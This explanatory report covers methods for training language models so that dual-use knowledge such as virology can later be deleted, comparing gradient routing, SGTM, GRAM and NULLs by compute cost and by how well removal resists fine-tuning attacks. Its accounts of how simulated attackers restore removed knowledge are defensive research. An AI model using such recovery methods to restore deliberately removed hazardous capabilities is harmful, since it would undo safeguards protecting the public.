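# The Costs and Adoption Prospects of AI Models Built So That Capabilities Can Be Removed

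## What it means to build a model for removal, and how the cost is measured

Removability by design is a way of training language models so that a chosen body of knowledge, such as virology, collects in parts of the network that the developer can later delete without retraining the rest. Its main purpose is to control dual-use knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone develop either a vaccine or a weapon. The approach is still experimental. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. The AI company Anthropic collaborated on that work, but says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied the method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

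Training a model this way imposes constraints that ordinary training does not, which may leave the model somewhat weaker, raise the computing bill or add months of engineering. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer loses in performance, money or time by choosing the safer method.

### How a dense model learns

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then calculates how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the error. The list of these numbers is called the gradient. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this process over billions of tokens.

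In a dense model, the standard kind, every parameter helps process every token and can change in response. A paragraph about viral replication therefore adjusts the same parameters as a paragraph about mortgage law, and nothing in training rewards the network for keeping the two apart. Much of what the virology paragraph teaches is English grammar, the conventions of scientific papers and ordinary cell biology. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes the result as a single shared set of parameters, any of which may have been influenced by several sources.

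This makes later deletion hard. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) points out that it is very difficult to find the precise sub-network behind one ability in a finished model, and suggests that this may be why models relearn a concept so quickly after researchers prune it away. Even a well-targeted deletion affects weights that other abilities use. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal et al.) shows that when a model memorises natural-sounding passages, the memory becomes entangled with its general language ability. Entanglement, the overlap between what the developer wants to keep and what it wants to remove, is the field's central obstacle. The clean way around it is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted text, which for a frontier model means paying for a very expensive training run twice.

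### Designs that decide the location in advance

Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud and colleagues, controls which training data may update which parameters. The developer labels the text, reserves some parameters for the unwanted subject, and multiplies the gradient by a mask that is one for parameters the text may update and zero for the rest. The network can still use all its parameters to make predictions, because the mask limits only the updates. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this on a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the feed-forward block, which seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved parts. On a tenth of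 the remaining text they switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network would learn to work without them. After training they set the reserved parameters to zero, a step called ablation.

Roland and colleagues gave each sensitive subject its own module, a small extra feed-forward block beside the main one in every layer. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds the module's output to the main block's output only when the module is on. Virology text always updates the virology module, and it also updates the shared weights with a probability that the developer sets. In Anthropic's simplified description for a general audience, the shared weights stay frozen on such text, but in the experiments on real dual-use data they stayed frozen only about half the time. A higher update probability lets the shared weights benefit more from specialist text, but it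 also lets more of the specialist knowledge into them.

Ghosal and colleagues designed NULLs (natively unlearnable LLMs) around source-specific neurons. The unit of removal is a source, which can be as small as one article. Each feed-forward layer has a group of neurons that is always on and a large pool of others, a small selection of which turns on for each source. Their Wikipedia model had 500 always-on neurons per layer and a pool of 8,000, with 100 from the pool assigned to each of some 6 million articles. A random-number generator seeded with the article's identity picks the selection. Selections overlap, so the network need not grow with the number of articles.

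In NULLs, an article's distinctive facts settle mainly in its own neurons, even though no mask keeps them out of the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to interference: an article's own neurons receive fewer conflicting updates from other articles, so they fit its distinctive facts first and leave little error to push those facts into the shared neurons. Facts that occur in many articles do settle in the shared neurons, and they survive when one article is removed. A developer worried about virology as a whole would therefore have to define the source as a cluster of virology texts before training begins.

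The most direct way to keep knowledge separate is to train the parts of a model separately. DEMix, published by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues in 2021, gives each domain its own feed-forward block in every layer, and disabling a domain's blocks approximates a model that never trained on that domain. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with another approach, in which the developer trains a base model only on general text, freezes it, and then trains an adapter for each specialist subject. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and the usual kind is called LoRA. Leaving an adapter off removes its subject, because the base never trained on it. The usual objection to separate training is that the parts learn too little from one another. Roland and colleagues blame this for DEMix's poor results on subjects with little training text, since DEMix has no shared feed-forward block and each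 module has to relearn basic language from that small supply.

### What the developer hopes to gain

The main advantage of building a model for removal is that deleted knowledge is harder to restore. When a developer has only suppressed some knowledge in a finished model, an attacker can often restore it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of examples. If the developer has deleted the weights that held the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it to the model again. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the ablated model on the removed subject and measuring how fast performance returns. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, recovery took about as long as in a model trained without the material. However, Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker roughly half a million tokens, and they expect that an attacker with much more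 data or compute would recover part of a capability even from a model that had never trained on it.

The other hope is to get several products from one training run. Roland and colleagues use the term "capability profile" for the set of capabilities that one deployed version should have. Four modules, each on or off, give 2⁴ = 16 profiles. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could receive a version with virology while everyone else gets one without it, and a company that publishes its weights for download could remove all four modules first.

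For any one profile, the training text falls into three groups, which are measured separately in most cases. Core data is general text, retain data is specialist text whose capability the profile keeps, and forget data is specialist text whose capability it removes. A good result is high performance on core and retain data and low performance on forget data.

### Loss and the compute ratio

Capability cost is the performance on wanted tasks that a developer gives up by training for removability, at equal compute. Most of the research measures it through loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text it did not train on. Lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.50 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 8.2% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 2.51 means about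 8.1%.

It is hard to say from those numbers whether a gap of 0.01 matters. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before, so the same gap can be trivial early in training and expensive to close near the end. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into compute. They record the loss of an ordinary dense model about 100 times in the course of its training on all the data, and fit a smooth curve to the records. Then they read the curve backwards: given some loss, after how many steps did the ordinary model reach it? For a model *M* and a dataset *D*, the compute ratio is

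$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_0, D)\big)}$$

where ℓ is the loss at the end of training, *M*₀ is the ordinary model, and the inverse of *L* is the curve read backwards. At a ratio of 1.0, *M* does as well on *D* as the fully trained ordinary model. At 0.5 it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through.

An example with invented constants shows how the measure behaves. Suppose the ordinary model's loss follows

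$$L(s) = 2 + 0.5\,s^{-0.3}$$

where *s* is the fraction of training done. At the end, *s* = 1 and the loss is 2.50. A model built for removal finishes at 2.51. Setting 2.51 = 2 + 0.5·*s*^(−0.3) gives *s*^(−0.3) = 1.02, and so *s* = 1.02^(−1/0.3) ≈ 0.94. A loss only 0.4% higher has turned into a compute deficit of about 6%. Had the model finished at 2.60, which is 4% higher, the ratio would be 0.54.

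Small gaps in loss are magnified in the compute ratio because the loss curve is flat towards the end of training, where the last tenth lowers the loss by only 0.016. The effect is stronger on a flatter curve. With an exponent of −0.15 instead of −0.3, the same gap of 0.01 gives a ratio of 0.88. Equal gaps in loss on virology text and on general text can therefore represent quite different amounts of compute, which is the reason Roland and colleagues give for preferring the ratio.

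Their fitted curve has no constant floor like the 2 in the invented one. A model whose loss fell below such a floor would have no compute ratio. On their curve, every positive loss corresponds to some amount of training, so a model that beats the ordinary one gets a ratio above 1.0. These ratios depend on extending the curve past the point where the ordinary model stopped training, so they call for a little more caution than ratios below 1.0.

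Neither loss nor the compute ratio directly measures performance on real tasks. A ratio of 0.94 does not mean that the model answers 6% fewer questions correctly or writes noticeably worse code. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are ordinary words. Roland and colleagues consider it a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks, but grant that it may not give a complete picture. Shilov and colleagues had little choice but to rely on such measures, because their models were too small to yield meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities. Ghosal and colleagues did run four standard question sets on science and everyday reasoning, but the standard deviation of the average score was about 1.3 percentage points, which is large enough to hide a small drop in performance.

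On forget data, even perfect removal leaves the ratio well above zero. Much of a virology paper, for example, is plain scientific English, which a model can predict without any training on viruses, so a ratio of 0.5 on virology does not mean that half the virology is gone. The meaning of a given ratio also depends on the model's size. Roland and colleagues caution on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that larger models remain better in absolute terms at the subjects removed from them, even where the ratio falls.

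### The choice of baseline

The compute ratio compares a model built for removal only with a dense model trained on all the data. That comparison suits a developer whose alternative is to deploy an unrestricted model and guard it by other means.

A developer that would otherwise filter unwanted text out of its training data should measure the cost against a filtered model, which can make the cost look larger or smaller than a comparison with an unrestricted model would. Shilov and colleagues trained their filtered models for as many steps as the unrestricted one, so the steps that would have gone to biology went to other subjects. On general text, the filtered models did better than the unrestricted model and the routed model did slightly worse, so the routed model's cost is greater when measured against a filtered model. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the routed model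 did worse than a model trained without only the biology articles, but better than one trained without the neighbouring subjects as well.

Filtering yields one profile per training run, so a developer that wants five profiles needs five runs. Roland and colleagues credit GRAM with a fivefold saving in training compute on this basis. The saving is real only if the developer would otherwise have done all five runs in full. If it had only enough compute for one run, it would have to divide that compute among the five models. On the invented curve above, a model that stops after a fifth of the training has a loss of 2.81, which is much worse than the earlier figure of 2.51, although a sensible developer would narrow the gap by training smaller models. A developer that needs just one restricted version saves no training runs, so the relevant comparison is with one filtered model.

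## What routed training costs in general performance

Published tests of routed training have found losses in performance on general text ranging from nothing measurable to the equivalent of about 80% of training compute, and the newer designs do far better than the original. In an early test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, deleting the reserved neurons damaged the whole network so badly that it needed further training before it was usable. By mid-2026, the best routed models performed about as well on general text as an ordinary model. But the tests differ in model size, training text and baseline, so some of the improvement may come from easier conditions.

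### Expand, route, ablate

The first recipe came from Cloud and colleagues and has three steps. In the expand step, the developer adds randomly initialised neurons to some layers. In the route step, the developer trains the network from scratch on all the text, but lowers the learning rate (the size of each update) for the original neurons in those layers on selected tokens in the forget data. If the rate is zero, the original neurons learn nothing from those tokens, and if it is negative, each update makes them worse at predicting those tokens. The added neurons keep learning at the normal rate. In the ablate step, the developer deletes the added neurons and briefly trains the remaining network on retain data to repair the damage.

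The first test used a model of 28 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. The forget data was the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with data filtering and with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the forget data. Routing worsened performance on the stories that the model was supposed to keep, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

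The decline in general performance also makes the removal look more effective than it is, because a weaker model is worse at everything, including the removed subject. When all the forget stories were labeled, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. The routed model resisted it better than the RMU model did, but only equally well after a correction for the routed model's general decline. Routing did best only when some of the forget stories had no label.

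In the larger test, Cloud and colleagues targeted virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked 20 tokens, among them "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. On its own, deleting those neurons hurt general ability more than it hurt the target. The loss on ordinary educational web text rose from 2.93 to 4.86, which means the (geometric) average probability the model gave the correct next token fell from about 5.4% to 0.8%. The loss rose by less, 1.69, on a collection of biology texts that researchers use to test the removal of hazardous knowledge.

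After a short repair of 32 fine-tuning steps on web text, followed by a simulated attack with two of the biology texts, the general loss was only 0.03 above its level before the deletion, while the biology loss was still 0.18 above. The 0.03 gap is still not negligible. On the invented curve in the previous section, it would correspond to about 18% of the training run, although a real curve could give a quite different figure. The comparison is with the same routed model before deletion, so it leaves out any harm that routing did during training.

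The collapse probably happened because the reserved neurons took part in every prediction during training. Ordinary web text could update them too, and the rest of the network never learned to work without them. Later methods address this by switching the reserved parts off for some of the training.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Besides the practice runs with the reserved parts switched off, it applies the mask at a different point in the calculation, which substantially affects general performance.

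A simplified feed-forward block shows why. It has two matrices of weights. The first turns the input *x* into a list of neuron activations *h*, and the second turns the activations into the output *y*:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x), \qquad y = W_2 h$$

where σ is a simple non-linear function. Training works out the gradients backwards from the error *L*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W_2^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\odot\sigma'(W_1x)\Big)\,x^{\top}$$

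The error signal that the block passes down to earlier layers also runs through ∂*L*/∂*h*.

The original method masks ∂*L*/∂*h*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. On a biology text, this zeroes the entry for each shared neuron and, as intended, the update to that neuron's weights in *W*₁. But the gradient passed to earlier layers then lacks the contribution of every masked neuron, so even the reserved parameters in those layers learn from a distorted error signal. The mask also doesn't stop biology text from updating the shared neurons' outgoing weights in *W*₂, whose gradient does not depend on ∂*L*/∂*h*.

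On labelled biology text, SGTM computes every gradient in full, then sets the shared parameters' gradients to zero just before the update. This text therefore updates only the reserved parameters, using the true error. The practice runs use 10% of the other text, and the remaining 90% trains the whole network as usual.

The main test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. When Shilov and colleagues ran the original activation-masking method on the same task, the resulting model had about the same losses as a filtered model that had done only 20% of its training. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge was far smaller. Shilov and colleagues report it as 5% of training compute in some places and 6% in others.

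That percentage is close in spirit to the compute ratio, but it comes from a different curve. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a formula of the form

$$\ell = \alpha\,C^{-\beta}$$

to their final losses, where *C* is training compute. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model with 5% less compute would have reached the same loss. The figure describes lost learning and leaves out any extra time that the masking takes to run.

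They compared SGTM with two kinds of filtering. The weak filter removed only articles a classifier had labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The penalties below are relative to an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (culture, geography, history) | −10% | −15% | 5% |
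| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Biology (higher means better removal) | 95% | 96% | 99% |

A negative penalty means that the filtered model performed better than the ordinary one, so a developer who chooses SGTM over the weak filter gives up more than 5%. SGTM's general performance corresponds to 0.95 of the ordinary model's compute, and the weak filter's corresponds to 1.10. In compute terms, SGTM's shortfall is therefore about 14% against the weak filter (0.95 / 1.10 ≈ 0.86) and about 17% against the strict filter.

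A separate part of the study gives a rough check on these figures. For a fine-tuning experiment, Shilov and colleagues identified when the filtered models had about the same general loss as the finished SGTM model. The weakly filtered model reached that level after 8,500 of its 9,689 training steps, or 88%, and the strictly filtered model after 8,000, or 83%.

The exact percentages are still somewhat doubtful. Removing biology gave the weakly filtered model only about 4% more other text to train on, which seems too little to explain a 10% gain. Either biology text interferes with learning about history and geography, or the conversion from loss to compute is off by several percentage points. If the conversion is off, the difference between 5% and 6% is not meaningful, and the difference between 2% and 9% may not be either.

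SGTM reduced general performance more in another experiment, where a 64-million-parameter model was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. With 1% of the Spanish deliberately left unlabelled, SGTM's final loss on English was about the same as a filtered model's after 80% of its training, even though the filtered model skipped almost all the Spanish and so used far less compute in total. Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens in this experiment, while biology made up 3.7% in the Wikipedia experiment. The reduction may well grow with the share of the text that the developer wants to isolate, but the two experiments also differ in model size and kind of text, so comparing them can't confirm this.

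Routed training can also weaken the full version of a model, which a developer may want to keep for vetted users. Before deletion, the standard SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, presumably because only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer could learn from the labelled articles. Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser setting that reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the feed-forward blocks' outgoing weights. The biology penalty before deletion fell to 30%, and general knowledge was 1% better than in the ordinary model. However, removal was weaker, with a biology penalty of 88% after deletion, compared with 95% for the weak filter.

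Although SGTM weakens general performance, its removal of biology knowledge holds up well under fine-tuning. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to return to the ordinary model's loss. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and a model treated with RMU only 50. When Shilov and colleagues instead used earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were only as capable as the SGTM model, SGTM and the weak filter took about equally long, so SGTM's small lead over the weak filter was probably due to its weaker general performance.

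### Modules that switch on and off

In GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, a layer's feed-forward output is the sum of the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here *E*₁ is the large core block, *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules, and each *m* is 1 or 0. The core block is always on, so *m*₁ is 1. To remove virology, the developer sets the virology module's *m* to 0 or deletes the module's weights.

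GRAM trains on two types of batches, which are groups of texts that the program processes together. In a batch of general text, the core block is on and the program updates all the shared weights. With a probability called core robustness, it also switches on and updates one module chosen at random, so that the shared weights work with or without a module on. In a batch of specialist text, the core block and the matching module are on. The program updates the module and, with a probability called auxiliary spread, the shared weights too.

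The third setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how often each specialist subject appears in training compared with its natural share of the text. Raising it helps the module but leaves less training time for general text.

The clearest figures come from another collection of about 2 million children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave each of four topics, such as alien encounters, its own module and treated the other 44 as core data. The models had 26 million parameters. The table shows compute ratios averaged over five capability profiles. The last column shows the forget measurement after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model on a small sample of the removed stories.

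| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters (LoRA) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt (post-hoc unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on forget data. Its core score was as good as filtering's, but the fine-tuning undid nearly all of the removal. The adapters and the separate copies lost more on core data, probably because the second stage of training used part of a fixed compute budget, leaving less for the base model. DEMix, which has no large shared block, scored only 0.25.

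GRAM scores about 0.02 below filtering. With three training runs per method, the 90% confidence intervals were ±0.03 for GRAM and ±0.015 for filtering, so they overlap, and the true difference could be zero or about 0.04. Part of the gap to 1.0 may reflect the size of the network. To keep the comparison fair, Roland and colleagues made GRAM's core block narrower than the ordinary model's (1,856 neurons against 2,048) and gave each module 192 neurons. With every module off, GRAM therefore uses 9% fewer feed-forward neurons than the ordinary model.

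The stories also give some sense of how deletion affects the writing. In one prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The two versions were about equally coherent. This is only one sample, but it is consistent with the numbers.

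Adding modules did not seem to raise the cost. Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 while holding specialist stories at a fifth of the training text, and the core ratio stayed at around 0.88 throughout. (The lower level is not comparable with the 0.94 above, because the mixture of text was different.)

For the more realistic test, they trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four specialist subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Filtering reached a core ratio of 0.99, and GRAM's was about the same. In a related experiment, Roland and colleagues gradually turned up single modules from fully off to fully on. The core ratio stayed at about 1.0 throughout, while the ratio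 on virology rose to about 0.98.

These ratios already include the effects of two small handicaps, so a core ratio near 1.0 is a good result. GRAM has slightly more active parameters than the ordinary model when a module is on, so Roland and colleagues shortened its training to keep total compute equal. They also trained it on specialist text at three or four times its natural share, which works out to about 2% less general text.

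It is harder to say why the cost was smaller here than with the children's stories, because the experiments differed in several ways. The model was about 30 times larger. Its core block was as wide as the ordinary model's, while the core block in the stories experiment was narrower. The specialist subjects also made up only 1% of the natural mixture, compared with roughly a twelfth in the stories experiment if the story topics were of similar size. This small share limits how much the experiment can show about general performance, because around 97% of the training was on general text, where the only change from ordinary training was an occasional extra module. A developer that wanted to isolate all of cybersecurity, including the ordinary programming knowledge around it, would be routing far more. Runs with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters gave similar core results, but they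 used the same 1% share.

GRAM resisted a fine-tuning attack about as well as the adapters did at 800 million parameters, and far better than MaxEnt, which lost most of its effect.

### Neurons for each source

NULLs, by Ghosal and colleagues, activates only selected neurons for each training document. The code multiplies the neurons' activations by a list of ones and zeros. A neuron with a zero contributes nothing to the prediction and learns nothing from the document, so the method needs no gradient mask. When several documents share a training context, the code also stops attention from carrying information between them. To remove a source later, the developer either stops switching its neurons on or sets their weights to zero.

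The test of general performance used models of 1 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Question set | NULLs | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.428 | 0.434 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.643 | 0.645 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.639 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.555 |

The half-point lead for NULLs on WinoGrande is well within the margin of error, so it does not show a difference between the two models. The test also would not reveal that one model is slightly worse, because both score barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing on two-choice questions.

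Ghosal and colleagues describe the ordinary model as "parameter-matched" but don't say whether they counted active parameters (those that process a given token) or total parameters (all those that the developer must store). The distinction matters because each layer of the NULLs model for Wikipedia stores 8,500 feed-forward neurons but uses only 600 of them on any one token. If the ordinary model had the same total number of parameters, NULLs matched its performance while using about a fourteenth as many feed-forward neurons per token, and the method appears to sacrifice very little. If it had the same number of active parameters, NULLs had to store about fourteen times as many feed-forward neurons to match its performance, and so needed more memory.

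A second comparison tested factual knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues turned sentences from individual Wikipedia articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. The score was the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. NULLs and the ordinary model had similar scores. Scores depended heavily on the number of neurons per source. In models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia, the average score was about 1 with 50 neurons per article, so the right answer was hardly more likely than the wrong ones. With 250 neurons per article, it was about 5.8.

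To choose which neurons to activate outside a test, Ghosal and colleagues propose comparing the user's prompt with a numerical summary of each source and activating the neurons of the closest one. For a question that draws on two articles, such as which of two battles came first, this system activates the neurons specific to only one. How much this reduces general performance is unknown, and they leave such questions to future work.

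Permanent deletion has a hidden cost as well, which follows from the design. Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 neurons in the pool, chosen at random, so setting one article's neurons to zero also removes about 1.25% of every other article's. After *k* deletions, the share of the pool that survives is on average

$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{8000}\right)^{k}$$

which falls to one half at *k* = 55. A company that permanently deleted 55 articles, out of some 6 million, would lose half of the network's article-specific neurons. Leaving the neurons in place but never using them avoids this, and in their tests Ghosal and colleagues did just that, with the neurons of the next-closest source switched on instead. But a company that publishes its weights cannot rely on it, because anyone who downloads the model could switch the neurons back on. Larger sources would ease the problem, since a developer might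 then make only a handful of deletions.

To test robustness, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as a single source. With the books' neurons turned off, the model relearned Harry Potter during fine-tuning at about the same pace as a model trained without the books. A post-hoc unlearning method failed within 10 steps. Prompts that a search algorithm optimised to extract the text worked no better on NULLs than on the model trained without the books.

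### The costs side by side

| Method | Size and text | Compared with | Cost on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | 28 million parameters, children's stories | Filtering and RMU | Higher loss, in proportion to the text routed |
| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | 0.7 billion, web text | The same model before deletion | Loss up 1.94, then up 0.03 after repair |
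| Gradient routing (run by Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million, Wikipedia | Weakly filtered model | About 80% of compute |
| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million, Wikipedia | Ordinary model | 5% or 6% of compute |
| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million, Wikipedia | Weakly filtered model | About 12% to 14% of compute |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 26 million, children's stories | Ordinary model | Compute ratio 0.94 (filtering 0.96) |
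| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 800 million, web text, code and papers | Ordinary model | Compute ratio near 1.0 (filtering 0.99) |
| NULLs (Ghosal and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | "Parameter-matched" ordinary model | None detectable (0.560 against 0.555) |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because no two of these groups used both the same text and the same baseline. In the only direct comparisons among the four methods, SGTM beat the original gradient routing on Wikipedia and on the English and Spanish stories. It seems reasonable to conclude that a well-designed method reduces performance on general text by the equivalent of a few percent of training compute or less, if the isolated subject is a small part of the training data.

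All of these models are also far from what a frontier developer sells. They predict text and have not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. None of the four groups tested problems that take many steps of reasoning, or long tasks such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. A small weakness could matter more there than in an average over tokens. In a hypothetical 100-step task that a single mistake ruins, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98.9% of the time would succeed 33% of the time. Nobody has measured whether routed training causes even that small a drop per step.

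## What is lost when subjects cannot learn from one another

In a dense model, training on one subject often improves others, an effect researchers call transfer. A subject confined to its own module can do little to help the rest of the network learn, and this loss of transfer is a large part of why making capabilities removable leaves a model less capable. In published tests, the loss was small when the modules were developed from a well-trained shared model, but in one test it was severe when the modules had too little in common. Separation can also improve performance, because subjects that share parameters sometimes interfere with each other.

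### Why isolation has a cost

Suppose a training program takes one small step, of size η, on a specialist text. Let *g*ₛ be the gradient of the loss on that text and *g*₀ the gradient of the loss on general text, both taken over the shared weights only. If specialist text updates the shared weights with probability *p*, the general loss changes on average by about

$$\Delta L_0 \approx -\,p\,\eta\; g_0 \cdot g_s$$

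Transfer occurs when the two gradients point in similar directions, so their dot product is positive and the general loss falls. Interference occurs when they point in opposing directions and the general loss rises. At *p* = 0, specialist text does not update the shared weights, so neither occurs.

The same step also changes the loss on the specialist text itself, through the shared weights, by about

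$$\Delta L_s \approx -\,p\,\eta\,\lVert g_s\rVert^2$$

This quantity is never positive. Whenever specialist text updates the shared weights, they learn some of the specialist subject, and what they learn stays behind when the developer deletes the module. General text gains only as far as the two gradients agree. (Both formulas are approximations for small, plain gradient steps, and the optimisers that developers actually use rescale each step.)

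Routing methods still allow transfer in one direction, so Ghosal and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that these methods eliminate joint learning across sources. A GRAM module works on features that the shared weights compute, so it benefits from what those weights learned from general text. But training on specialist text doesn't improve performance on general text while the shared weights are frozen. Training on one specialist subject doesn't help with another either, because nuclear physics papers never update the virology module and could only improve its performance through the shared weights.

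### The exchange rate between sharing and removal

Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off on the children's stories by varying *p*, GRAM's auxiliary spread. The table gives compute ratios, and its middle row comes from their main comparison, which used the same setting for core robustness.

| Probability that specialist text updates shared weights | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget, after fine-tuning |
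|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Going from full isolation to full sharing raises general performance (core) by 0.07 and performance on the retained subjects (retain) by 0.16, but it also raises forget by 0.20. Removal therefore weakens by about 0.03 for each 0.01 gained in general performance, and by only a little more than 0.01 for each 0.01 gained on the retained subjects. The last column, which matters most to a developer worried about misuse, shows that at full sharing a simulated attacker with just 128 short passages from each removed topic brought the model back to 0.97, so deleting the module had done little more than suppress the knowledge.

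Early increases in sharing seem to offer a better trade than later ones. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 produced more than half of the gain on core, alongside 40% of the rise in forget. The gap between retain and forget narrowed only from 0.19 to 0.18, and was still 0.15 at full sharing. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5. But the core figures have error margins of about 0.03, so the shape of the curve is only suggestive.

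It is also unclear how much of the fall in core comes from lost transfer. With *p* at 0, the shared weights miss the updates from the isolated topics, which are about 8% of the total, and a drop from 0.97 to 0.90 is about what one would expect from training 8% less. A developer could reverse that part of the fall by training for longer. The fall in retain is twice as large and harder to explain this way. The small module has to learn everything distinctive about its topic by itself, so its limited capacity may contribute as much as limited sharing.

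Another result could be evidence of transfer, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, a perfectly filtered model had a core ratio of 0.92, while a model whose filter missed half of the specialist text reached 0.99. Roland and colleagues suggest that the specialist text helped with general text. That would be a surprisingly large effect, since all the specialist text together made up only about 1% of the training data. Their filtered models at 800 million parameters also reached 0.99 on core anyway.

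Adapters have no comparable setting. Their base model never trains on specialist text, so the developer can only shift effort between the base and the adapters. When Roland and colleagues did this, core rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and retain fell from 1.06 to 0.90, while forget barely changed.

### What happens when modules share too little

DEMix shows that isolating domains can work very badly. Its domains share attention layers and embeddings but no feed-forward block. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured a retain ratio of 0.18 for DEMix, even lower than its core ratio of 0.25.

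Each isolated topic made up only about 2% of the text, and its block had to relearn basic language from that, which explains the retain score. This also weakened some of the writing. For example, given the opening of a story about a boy with ten minutes left before a fireworks display, DEMix's block for deadline stories wrote twice in one sentence that time was running out.

Unbalanced data doesn't explain the core score as well, because the core block trained on 44 of the 48 topics, which should have been plenty. Roland and colleagues attribute both failures to the missing common block. Another possibility is that DEMix's blocks, being equal in size, were each narrower than GRAM's core block, which would hurt performance on any text. The test is good evidence against giving a small subject its own block with no other block alongside it, but weaker evidence against modular training in general.

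### Training experts apart and joining them afterwards

In a larger body of work, researchers train the parts separately on purpose, usually so that several teams or data owners can contribute to one model. Most of these designs end as a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The model has to store every expert, even those it rarely uses.

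The early versions differ mainly in how they combine the parts. Branch-Train-Merge (2022) copies a trained model several times, trains each copy on its own subject, and then combines the copies, for example by averaging their predictions. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) turns the copies' feed-forward blocks into experts, averages their other weights, and then trains the whole model on all the subjects together. This last stage helps the parts work as one model, but it also lets data from every subject update every shared weight, so a developer could not assume that deleting an expert later would also remove the model's knowledge of its subject.

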